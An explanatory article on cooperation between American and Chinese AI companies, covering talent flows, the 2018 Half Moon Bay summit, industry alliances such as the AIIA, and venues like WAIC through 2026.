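# Cooperation between Silicon Valley and China's AI industry through summits and alliances

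## What counts as cooperation between US and Chinese AI companies?

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, together with Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI models run on. The Chinese companies include the older internet groups Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the equipment maker Huawei, and younger model developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. "Silicon Valley" is a loose label for the American companies. Most of them and many of their investors work in or around the area, but Microsoft's headquarters are near Seattle.

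US and Chinese AI companies compete for customers and often for engineers. They also meet at conferences, sell each other's products, publish research together and talk about safety. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), hopes for a global approach to AI safety depend on the two countries working together, but each sees the other as the problem.

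### How the two industries became linked before 2018

Cooperation began with Chinese students going to American universities for doctorates. Historically, around nine in ten stayed for the long term. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 100 had first degrees from China and were working at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. These figures cover only people who had already reached the United States by 2019. They leave out researchers who never left China, a group Sheehan and Zhuang think is growing.

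The ten who went back are influential despite their small number. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. American start-ups now build products on Moonshot's Kimi models.

Corporate laboratories were another link. Microsoft (1998) announced its first Asian research laboratory, in Beijing, and promised to work closely with the Chinese government and local universities. The laboratory became Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft's twentieth-anniversary account, *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, counts about 7,000 alumni and more than 5,000 papers. It also quotes Baining Guo, who joined at the start, passing on an unattributed estimate that over half of China's technology leaders came from the laboratory, but gives no count to support it. Critics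 agree that the laboratory had a large influence, but regret it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* argues that it trained a generation of experts for a rival state and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance. Microsoft and its critics both have a reason to make the laboratory look important, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The laboratory is still open, and Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

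The Chinese company Baidu also opened a research and development centre in Sunnyvale, California, in May 2014. It hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had founded Google's deep learning team, to run its laboratories in China and the United States (Baidu, 2014). Baidu planned to spend $300 million on the Californian laboratory over five years, according to Fierce Wireless' *Baidu's Silicon Valley R&D center targets deep learning*.

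Cooperation also included venture capital. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 US investors, including the investment arms of Intel and Qualcomm, took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies, according to a Georgetown University count reported in the South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*. Those deals came to about $40 billion, or 37 per cent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in the period. That total includes money from other investors in the same deals, so the American share was smaller by an unknown amount.

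The guests at the first US-China AI Tech Summit, held in Silicon Valley in June 2018, came from industries that already shared teachers, employers and shareholders. *AI Keeps China, U.S. From Decoupling Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (Cheng, 2025) reports that speakers at a technology conference in Lisbon argued that shared models, business incentives and the exchange of talent still prevent either country from detaching fully. The speakers included a longtime investor in China and the co-founder of a Chinese education company, who both have a stake in that being true.

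### Five kinds of cooperation

Because "cooperation" is too vague a term to test, it helps to divide it into five kinds, based on what passes between the parties: talk, trade, joint research, shared standards and shared safety commitments.

Talks involve only an exchange of information and opinions, and create no obligations. The best-known example is the Geneva meetings of July and October 2023. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts there to discuss the risks of AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, which cites a Financial Times report. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Strictly speaking, then, China's AI industry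 was not represented.

Trade is the exchange of products, services and money. Microsoft, for instance, offers DeepSeek's R1 model to customers of its Azure cloud service. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) uses this as evidence that business ties survive. The article comes from Chinese state media and argues a position, but readers can check for themselves whether Azure offers R1. The article also reports that the US government had just ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. R1 is a borderline case of trade because DeepSeek had already published the model for anyone to use, so Microsoft could sell access to it without buying anything from DeepSeek.

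In joint research, people share ideas, data and code and publish papers together. Microsoft Research Asia's long collaboration with Chinese universities is an example. This kind of cooperation has been shrinking. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Such cooperation is also fragile. In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference published a handbook that appeared to bar every institution under US sanctions, including Huawei and SenseTime. They reversed the rule four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, but Chinese scientific bodies had already called for a boycott. One of the largest still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference towards a scientist's record.

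Shared standards are specifications that the parties agree on so that their products work together or their test results are comparable. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, runs an initiative on trust and identity for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People's Daily Online reports that the initiative's co-chair, Debora Comparin, went to the Wuzhen Summit, China's yearly internet conference, in November 2026 to find out how Chinese agents could work with systems from elsewhere. That is a good reason to develop a standard, but a published one is still a long way off.

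Shared safety commitments are promises about a company's own conduct. Baidu made one in October 2018, when it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a US-led body whose members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" a common set of tenets. The tenets include protecting privacy and answering to a broad range of people. Because members promise only to "endeavor" to uphold them, a company could join without changing its products. A vague promise may require less of a company than a small sale, so the five kinds of cooperation can't be ranked from weak to strong.

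### Who takes part

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part, and Track 1 means talks between governments. On 14 May 2024 officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva from five government ministries and agencies and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes the discussion as "candid and constructive". Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has called it "shambolic" and said that the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The current Track 1 channel is the US-China AI dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September 2026 that the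 two governments had just held a first exchange. Days later Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that another was due by November.

Track 2 means talks among non-officials, such as academics, former officials and company staff. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend (Guest and Williams, 2024, *Topics for track IIs*). The longest-running Track 2 on AI, between Brookings and Tsinghua, began in 2019. Hass's remark about the 2024 talks comes from *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast about that dialogue. On the same podcast, R. David Edelman, another participant, argues that Track 2 is useful because officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues". Outsiders can explore where policies might overlap, he says, while governments keep "total deniability" about whatever comes of it.

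A government that can disown a dialogue's results can also ignore them. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced a joint glossary of AI terms, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay that strongly favours such work, concedes that no mechanism carries those definitions into the work of the US standards agency. It adds that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or the state's. Many Chinese participants work for state institutions, so a meeting that Americans consider Track 2 may be closer to Track 1.5 on the Chinese side.

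A similar question applies to industry alliances, in which member companies, often with research institutes, organise meetings, standards or joint projects. Some are independent, such as the Partnership on AI, which companies choose to join, help pay for and can leave, as Baidu did in 2020. Knight (2020), in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, reported that Baidu cited the cost of membership. Knight estimated the fee in the low to mid six figures of dollars, while Baidu's revenue the year before was $15.4 billion, so cost seems unlikely to be the whole reason. Relations between the two countries were getting worse at the time, but nobody has shown that this was why Baidu left.

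A government can also set up an alliance. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) began in October 2017 under the state planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) examines its membership list as of March 2020. Companies made up 511 of the 567 named members, which fits the alliance's description of itself as market-driven. But state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, the top tier of membership. The alliance also helps distribute public money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition, iDeepWise, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

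The AIIA has since grown from 241 members, an early count given in Wang's *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new norm*, to 1,439 by February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). At that month's meeting, an industry ministry official named deeper international collaboration as one of four priorities. Luong and Arnold point out that Chinese planners studied American, European and Japanese alliances of government, universities and business. The difference is that the Chinese state steers its alliances more. An American company that signs an agreement with the AIIA is dealing with Chinese ministries as well as Chinese firms.

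### Some terms

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. A rival can build on such a model without meeting its developer.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. It can transfer capabilities from one company to another even when the stronger company has published nothing.

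Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can go to foreign countries or persons. In 2026 the US Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai citing Reuters.

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, or how it behaves when people misuse it. For example, a tester might check whether a model will help someone break into a computer network.

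### What would count as evidence

Friendly statements are not enough to establish whether this contact changes how the companies compete or how safely they build AI. When Baidu left the Partnership on AI, for example, it said in a statement that it "shares the vision" of the group.

Similar opinions on both sides are also weak evidence of cooperation. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, calls it encouraging that three AI leaders have begun to speak publicly about safety and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks). They are Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind; Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of DeepSeek; and Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai. Their views may be converging, but they work on the same technology and read the same papers, so they could have reached the same worries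 without talking to each other.

Better evidence is an action by a company that outsiders can check, such as changing a safety policy, adopting a standard in its products, or signing and carrying out a contract. It also matters who makes a promise. In March 2024, researchers from both countries met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including systems that copy themselves without human approval. Guest and Williams note that some of the signatories came from companies. Professors who sign cannot commit a laboratory to anything, and even an executive's signature commits one only if the company then acts on it. If a company does change what it does, there must also be evidence that the contact between the two sides led to the change, because a new law or a competitor's move might have produced it anyway.

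This test can miss the effects of quiet diplomacy. The public learned of the 2023 Geneva meetings from a newspaper months later, and a conversation there could have changed someone's mind without leaving a trace. Missing evidence therefore does not prove that talks achieve nothing, but talks should not get credit for results that nobody can identify. The same test applies to critics' claim that contact has strengthened a competitor. If it has, someone should be able to trace a product, a skill or a piece of knowledge back to that contact.

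## What did the 2018 US-China AI Tech Summit promise, and what came of it?

The first US-China AI Tech Summit took place on 29 June 2018 at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Half Moon Bay, on the coast south of San Francisco. The one-day event included seven panels, two onstage interviews and a speech from China's AIIA. Pitch to Sand Hill's *US-China AI Tech Summit on June 29, in Half Moon Bay* (2018), a notice to members of a local meetup group, advertised executives from more than 30 technology companies and over a dozen large venture capital firms.

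The summit makes a good test case because its hosts announced in advance what it was supposed to lead to.

### Three hosts and seven panels

The idea for the summit came from Helen Liang, co-president of the AI Alliance of Silicon Valley. She also founded FoundersX Ventures, a firm that has invested in more than 30 technology companies, many of them in AI, according to The Org's *Helen Liang*. Liang took the proposal to The Future Society, a non-profit that began at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014. Economou, Miailhe and Hodes recall in *The Future Is Cognitive* that they saw "an opportunity for impact", since no international rules for AI could work without the two largest investors in the technology.

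AIIA, the Chinese alliance set up under four government bodies, was the third host. An event listing on Meetup called it "the official industry body behind China's AI Strategy", so American guests could have known they were meeting a semi-official partner. No American government agency or national trade association was among the hosts.

Some of the people involved also had business interests in the event. A partner at Liang's firm spoke on the finance panel. The programme included H5, the company that Nicolas Economou of The Future Society runs, on the law panel. Cyrus Hodes, an adviser to The Future Society, appears as a FoundersX partner in the Federation of American Scientists' *Cyrus Hodes*, a profile from 2020 or later. These ties are a reason to be careful with the hosts' own accounts of how important the day was, though none of them is improper.

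Several people who attended or summarised the panels listed the speakers. The fullest accounts are Coresight Research's *Top Takeaways from the US-China AI Tech Summit, Part 1* and *Part 2* (both 2018). Finadium, a finance research company, published a summary of the finance panel, and Diplomatic Courier's *AI for Good* covers the last panel of the day. The table compares these accounts with the programme.

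| Panel | Organisations on the programme | Organisations whose speakers appear in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Future mobility | Baidu, SF Express, Nissan, GGV Capital, Energy Foundation | Baidu Capital, SAIC Capital, Nissan, Zoox, Energy Foundation |
| Robotics and drones | DJI, Postmates, Sinovation Ventures, Aptonomy, CEG Ventures | The same five, plus Elementary Robotics and Stanford University |
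| AI for enterprise | Intel, Salesforce, JD Capital, Soul Machines, Markable, TrustPath | Intel, JD Capital, Soul Machines, Markable, TrustPath, Fenox Venture Capital |
| Healthcare | Google, Baidu, Color Genomics, Genetron, Fosun Capital | Google, Baidu USA, Color Genomics, Petuum, ObEN, MIT Technology Review |
| Finance | IBM Watson, LendingClub, JD Finance, Pintec, Blockchain Hero | IBM Watson, LendingClub, Blockchain Hero, Hanwha Asset Management, FoundersX Ventures, Ayasdi |
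| Law | Microsoft, H5, ClearAccessIP, Covington & Burling, Paul Hastings | Microsoft, Covington & Burling, Paul Hastings |
| AI for good | AI4ALL, World Economic Forum, The Future Society, Carnegie Endowment, Aspen Institute, TAE Technologies | AI4ALL, Carnegie Endowment, Aspen Institute, TAE Technologies, University of Maryland, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, IEEE Standards Association |

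Five Chinese firms on the programme (SF Express, Genetron, Fosun Capital, JD Finance and Pintec) do not appear in the accounts. They may have attended anyway, since the accounts omit some speakers. Coresight's photo caption for the finance panel names only two of at least six. Salesforce is also missing, so last-minute changes were not limited to Chinese firms.

Baidu's speakers came from its investment arm and its American subsidiary. The drone maker DJI sent its head of US research, and the carmaker SAIC and the online retailer JD.com sent people from their investment arms. These speakers could look for deals, but negotiating technical standards or changing policy at headquarters was probably not their job. The programme listed no mainland Chinese company for the law and "AI for good" panels, where much of the discussion of bias, misuse and governance took place.

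### The calls for joint ventures and common standards

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was the headline guest. "I'm hoping there are more and more joint ventures and investment both directions", he said, according to The Week, an Indian magazine quoting the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Coresight, which follows the retail industry, reported the same interview as a talk about product design, including Wozniak's theory that Elon Musk built a large electric car because Musk has a large family.

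Wozniak had not run anything at Apple for decades and could not commit the company to a joint venture. His proposal was not new either, since Google had announced a $550 million investment in JD.com eleven days earlier.

The more specific proposal was for common standards, which Zhu (2018) reported in *AI experts push for common standards* for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Liang argued that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body that publishes technical standards, was doing similar work to Chinese organisations, so they could work together. She thought autonomous vehicles and medical AI would be the easiest places to start because they directly affect people's daily lives. Cao Feng, a technologist at AIIA, said the Chinese side looked forward to joining in, but he also saw a difficulty because the American industry concentrated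 on basic research and the Chinese on applications.

Liang gives a reason to want such standards, but cars and medicine look like hard places to begin. Each country regulates both through its own authorities, which would have to accept a common standard before a company could rely on it. David Vance Wagner of the Energy Foundation, who spoke on the mobility panel, pointed out that the two countries had different infrastructure, though he expected them to share the technology in the end. Nan Zhou of Baidu Capital saw opportunities for the United States in sharing data from China's car market, according to Xinhua's *US, Chinese investors, professionals optimistic about AI-driven future mobility* (2018). But the account of the "AI for good" panel describes countries increasingly keeping data at home.

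Alpesh Shah, a senior director at the IEEE Standards Association, the organisation Liang wanted as a partner, sat on the summit's "AI for good" panel. In his reported remarks, he discussed tax incentives for companies that design AI ethically but did not mention a joint project with AIIA. On the same panel, Anil Gupta, a business professor at the University of Maryland, suggested that a global AI council could check data for bias.

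### What happened to the promises

Before the summit, its hosts announced that it would "catalyze" a series of industry forums, working groups and other collaborations. Afterwards, Xinhua and The Week ran almost the same sentence in the present tense and added a list of six fields, from mobility to law. Readers could easily have concluded that the groups already existed, although the wording came from the advance publicity.

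Liang made the larger claim that the gathering would "help shape global AI strategy, industry best practices and AI governance policy". The Future Society's leaders were more careful, calling the summit a "proof-of-concept" and saying they hoped to build more bridges "in the coming months".

One result is on record, a special report that the magazine Diplomatic Courier published with The Future Society. The chapter on "AI for good" appeared on 6 November 2018, and Diplomatic Courier's *AI in Enterprise* followed three days later. Both summarise what the panellists said. For example, the enterprise speakers thought the American and Chinese start-up scenes complemented each other, and said Chinese AI companies were valued at three to five times as much as their Bay Area counterparts. Neither chapter sets out a work plan or names the members of a working group.

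Searches found no second summit, and no dates, member lists or papers from the forums and working groups are easy to find. This is weak evidence that the participants never met again, because a dozen people can hold useful calls for a year and publish nothing, small organisations let their websites lapse, and notices in Chinese are easy to miss. But a technical standard is useless unless somebody publishes it, so it is reasonable to doubt that the summit led to one. Calls for common standards have continued. In April 2026, *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails* (Zhu, 2026), by the same China Daily reporter, described experts urging the two countries to agree on common safety standards.

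Influence on governance is the hardest promise to check, and the best lead is Economou's later work. Stanford HAI's *Nicolas Economou* lists the Half Moon Bay summit in June 2018 and a conference in Beijing on 26 November, five months after the summit. The Beijing entry cites an IEEE committee's draft principles on AI in legal systems, which is close to the exchange Liang had called for. But Economou already ran a legal technology company and spoke often on the subject, so he might have been invited to Beijing without the summit.

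Of the three hosts, AIIA kept growing and now has its own safety commitments. The Future Society is still active in AI governance and has organised a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law since 2019. The AI Alliance of Silicon Valley is much harder to trace. According to Liang's biography, she founded a "Tech for Good Think Tank" and hosted a "Global AI Summit 2018", which may be the Half Moon Bay event under another name or a separate one. If the alliance faded, that could explain why there was no second summit, since the group that had the idea was no longer there to organise it.

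### Tariffs, investment screening and the dispute over Google

Relations between the two governments are another possible explanation, though tariffs don't prevent anyone from holding a conference. On 6 July 2018, a week after the summit, the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on about $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated the same day. Washington had published its list of goods two weeks before the summit, so the hosts went ahead knowing the tariffs were coming.

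The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August, mattered more to the people at Half Moon Bay, because many of the Chinese guests were corporate investors looking for stakes in American start-ups. Until then, the government committee that screens foreign investment had mainly reviewed deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. The new law let it also review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gained a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. This made Chinese investment in American companies harder about six weeks after Wozniak had called for investment in both directions.

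Google, which had sent a speaker to the summit, came under pressure in March 2019, when General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking US military officer, told senators that its work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google had announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017. In June 2018, after employees protested, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Critics could therefore accuse Google of helping China while refusing to help its own country.

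Trump and Dunford then met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Boston Global Forum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* explains the worry that civilian technology can also give an army an advantage. Google denied working with the Chinese military, and neither Trump nor Dunford publicly identified a specific case of its research being used in a weapon. In July the investor Peter Thiel, who sat on the board of Google's rival Facebook, called for the FBI and CIA to investigate. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said soon afterwards that he and the president had looked into the matter and knew of no work with the Chinese government that raised concerns.

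Mnuchin's statement counts in Google's favour but doesn't fully address Dunford's concern about knowledge leaking from civilian research into military use. A company can contribute to that without dealing with an army, though an accusation this broad is almost impossible to disprove. Companies deciding whether to send someone to a US-China event probably paid more attention to the publicity than to the evidence.

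Political tension still can't be the whole explanation, because other meetings continued despite it. Asia Society Northern California, a branch of a long-established non-profit, held its second annual US-China technology conference in Silicon Valley in January 2020. Asia Society's *The Future of the U.S. and China* lists a State Department official and a Tencent legal director among the speakers, and a session on whether the two economies would separate. The organiser had permanent staff and sponsors, and it made the conflict the subject of the conference.

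The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held its first session in Beijing in October 2019. At the second, in Munich in February 2020, the two teams shared research they had done since the first, according to CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020). Having work to finish between meetings gave participants a reason to hold the next one.

Less than three weeks after the summit, a delegation from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2018) visited Google, Intel, Tesla and others in Silicon Valley, and invited AI companies to China's own conference, the first WAIC, in Shanghai that autumn. The mood there was much like that at Half Moon Bay. Tang Xiao'ou, co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said the Pacific was big enough for both countries' AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China urges AI elites to unite in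 ‘global village’*. Alibaba owned the newspaper, and its founder, Jack Ma, also spoke at the conference.

### Two other initiatives from 2018

Baidu entered two other cross-border arrangements in 2018, with different results. One was the Partnership on AI. IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook founded it in 2016 to publish research on subjects such as ethics, fairness and transparency, according to The Standard CIO's *Inteligencia artificial une los gigantes tecnologicos* (2016). Baidu joined in October 2018, after the tariffs and the investment law were in place, and left in 2020.

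The other was MLPerf, a set of tests for how fast computer systems run machine learning. Google, Baidu, Intel, AMD and researchers from universities including Harvard and Stanford launched it in May 2018, eight weeks before the summit. In the original test, each participant trained the same model on the same data until it reached a fixed level of accuracy, then reported how long that took. Participants could examine one another's submissions before the results came out, which made cheating difficult.

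The non-profit MLCommons took over MLPerf in December 2020, with Alibaba on its founding board. Baidu submitted its own training results in 2021 and 2022, after leaving the Partnership on AI, and Chinese server makers such as Inspur also took part. MLCommons was still publishing new rounds in 2025.

The Partnership on AI also still exists, but Chinese companies stayed involved in MLPerf and not in the Partnership. MLPerf gave them a commercial reason to stay, because customers use its scores to compare hardware and can't compare a supplier that doesn't take part with its rivals. Baidu gained some reputation and a voice in discussions from its membership of the Partnership on AI, but those benefits may have shrunk as relations worsened.

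MLPerf also needed much less agreement. Engineers who disagree about privacy or the role of the state can still agree on when to stop timing a test. Because the rules and results are public, it is also harder to accuse a participant of secretly passing something to the other side. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and MLPerf's narrow focus is a limitation, since a speed test doesn't measure whether a system is safe.

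The announcements for the Half Moon Bay summit listed six fields for the working groups to cover, but no chair, deadline or first task. MLPerf's founders, by contrast, started with a defined test and a call for results.

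## Where do the two industries meet now, and who organises the meetings?

The largest meetings between the two industries now take place in China rather than California, and Chinese government bodies run them. American hardware and cloud companies still exhibit there, but American frontier AI labs rarely appear on the programme. In the summer of 2026, executives from these labs joined heads of government at meetings in Europe.

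| Venue | Organiser | Who can attend | American companies | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Shanghai, July 2025 | Chinese ministries and the city of Shanghai | Ticket holders at the exhibition, invited guests elsewhere | Google, Amazon Web Services and Tesla on the exhibitor list | An action plan on AI governance and a proposal for a world AI organisation |
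| WAIC, July 2026 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | No frontier AI developer in the main accounts | The founding agreement of that organisation |
| Wuzhen Summit, November 2026 | World Internet Conference, a Beijing body with official backing | Invited guests at the summit, visitors at the expo | Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited | Technology awards and a safety report |
| G7 summit, Évian, June 2026 | French government | Invited guests | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce | Nine declarations by governments |
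| AI for Good summit, Geneva, July 2026 | International Telecommunication Union | Registered visitors | Executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Qualcomm on a new commission | Workshops and the commission's first meeting |

### WAIC, a trade fair with a head of state

Six central ministries and commissions, including the foreign ministry and the state planning commission, hosted WAIC in 2026. Their co-hosts were the internet regulator, two national science bodies and Shanghai's city government, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The list includes no foreign government, company or association.

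China Daily's *2026 AI conference sets new records in scale* (2026) reports more than 1,100 companies and 3,000 exhibits. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports 432 foreign speakers, as well as officials from 102 countries and international organisations. These official figures don't show how many of the foreigners were American, or how many worked for a company that builds AI.

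Access to the conference varied by venue. Anyone could see the exhibition for 168 yuan (about $25), though touts resold tickets for more than 1,000 yuan, Cao (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Heat, hardware and high stakes at China’s biggest World AI Conference*. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who attended, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that political leaders spoke in a separate building across the street.

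Some of the side meetings were private. On 18 July the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes that deals with foreign AI safety bodies, held an evening discussion of frontier AI safety for more than 70 people. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists members of the US delegation to WAIC and science officials from foreign embassies among the participants. That makes the discussion a Track 1.5 meeting, one that brings together officials and non-officials. The account also mentions "enterprises" without naming any.

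More senior Chinese leaders now attend the event. The premier first attended in 2024, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026), says Xi objected to what he called the "overstretching" of national security concerns. An American executive who accepts a speaking slot therefore joins a programme on which China's leader implicitly criticises American policy. This probably makes some executives less willing to go.

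### Which American companies go to Shanghai

WAIC used to attract more American sponsors and celebrities. In 2019, Elon Musk debated Alibaba's founder Jack Ma on stage. The number of American sponsors fell after that. Qu's *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week* reports that Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, was the only American sponsor left at one later conference, although Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla also planned to attend.

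In 2025 American companies were a very small share of the exhibitors but included some of the biggest names. According to a press preview reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), Tesla, Amazon Web Services and Google were on the exhibitor list, but Nvidia and China's DeepSeek were missing from the guest list. An exhibitor list doesn't prove attendance, but Zhu Shenshen (2025) of the city newspaper Shanghai Daily also names Google and Tesla among the overseas exhibitors.

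A company can rent a stand without sending anyone who works on its most advanced models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the fullest account of the 2025 speakers, with a detailed list of names. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, ran a forum at the conference, so it has an interest in the event's reputation. Most of the American speakers with an industry background had left their posts. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Harry Shum used to run AI research at Microsoft. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, was still a senior adviser to the company.

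Two other people had closer ties to the laboratories. Dan Hendrycks signed a statement at a scientists' meeting held alongside WAIC. He advises Musk's company xAI, but his main job is running a safety non-profit. David Patterson, a Turing Award winner who spoke at the safety session, had joined Google as an engineer in 2016. Concordia AI lists him by his prize, not his employer, so he may have been speaking only for himself.

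In 2026 even the former executives did not attend the World AI Conference. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes a steady decline in American representation and names several past guests who did not return, including Schmidt and Musk. The list also includes Henry Kissinger, who died in 2023, so it slightly overstates how many stayed away. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) collects opening-day comments from nearly 30 business leaders for Yicai, a state-owned news outlet in Shanghai. The only one it describes as coming from an American company is the founder of Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs.

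Google is the only American frontier AI developer known to have had a stand in 2025, and xAI had an adviser at a side meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear in these accounts of either year, though they may still have sent somebody. With 432 foreign speakers in 2026, a junior researcher on a small panel could easily go unreported, and an engineer could visit the exhibition on an ordinary ticket.

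Commercial interest explains much of the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a stand in Shanghai would win them few customers. Google and Amazon can sell cloud services and advertising to Chinese companies that operate abroad, and Zhu Shenshen writes that overseas exhibitors were courting such companies. There were many to court. KrASIA's *China's AI firms look outward as WAIC 2025 takes on global flavor* (2025) reports that Chinese exhibitors told interviewers expanding abroad was now a core priority. WAIC has become more international while its American presence has shrunk. In 2025 the organisers counted 156 foreign purchasing delegations from over a dozen countries, and the United Kingdom, Singapore and Malaysia sent national groups for the first time.

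### How WAIC serves self-reliance

The hosts also use the conference to make China less dependent on American technology. Shanghai's AI plan for 2019 to 2021 listed WAIC among the platforms that would "organize and gather global innovation resources" (Thome's translation). According to The Japan Times (2025), the top item on the 2025 agenda was how to help China leapfrog the United States in AI.

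Chinese companies announced two industry alliances at that conference, and all the members Reuters named were Chinese. The Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance joins developers of large language models, such as StepFun, with the chip makers Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame. It aims to build a complete domestic chain from chips to models to the data centres that run them. Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads are on the US Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them.

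Such an alliance has technical as well as political reasons. Most developers write software for Nvidia's chips and programming tools. A model that runs well on those chips may run slowly, or not at all, on a Huawei chip until engineers adapt it. If chip makers and model developers adapt a model together before its release, Chinese customers have less reason to wait for Nvidia's chips.

The other new body, the AI Committee of the Shanghai General Chamber of Commerce, aims more broadly to bring AI into other industries. Its members include SenseTime, the model developer MiniMax, the chip makers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, and StepFun, which belongs to both groups. A factory owner in the chamber could meet Chinese suppliers of both models and chips through the committee.

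A year later, the exhibition was full of the kind of product that the Model-Chip alliance wanted. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology at the Asia Society, describes racks of Chinese chips labelled as tested or "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. The equipment maker ZTE showed a system that accepts chips from Biren, MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX (Ma, 2026, *WAIC 2026*). The alliance may have helped, but American export controls had already given all these companies a reason to make their products work together.

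Huawei's new machine, the Atlas 950, shows that Chinese AI hardware has improved but is still behind. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them so they behave like one computer. Ma reports that the company demonstrated a version with 1,024 chips and described a design that extends to 8,192. The full version was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society's visitors, heard from people in the industry that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best international ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware through partners outside China.

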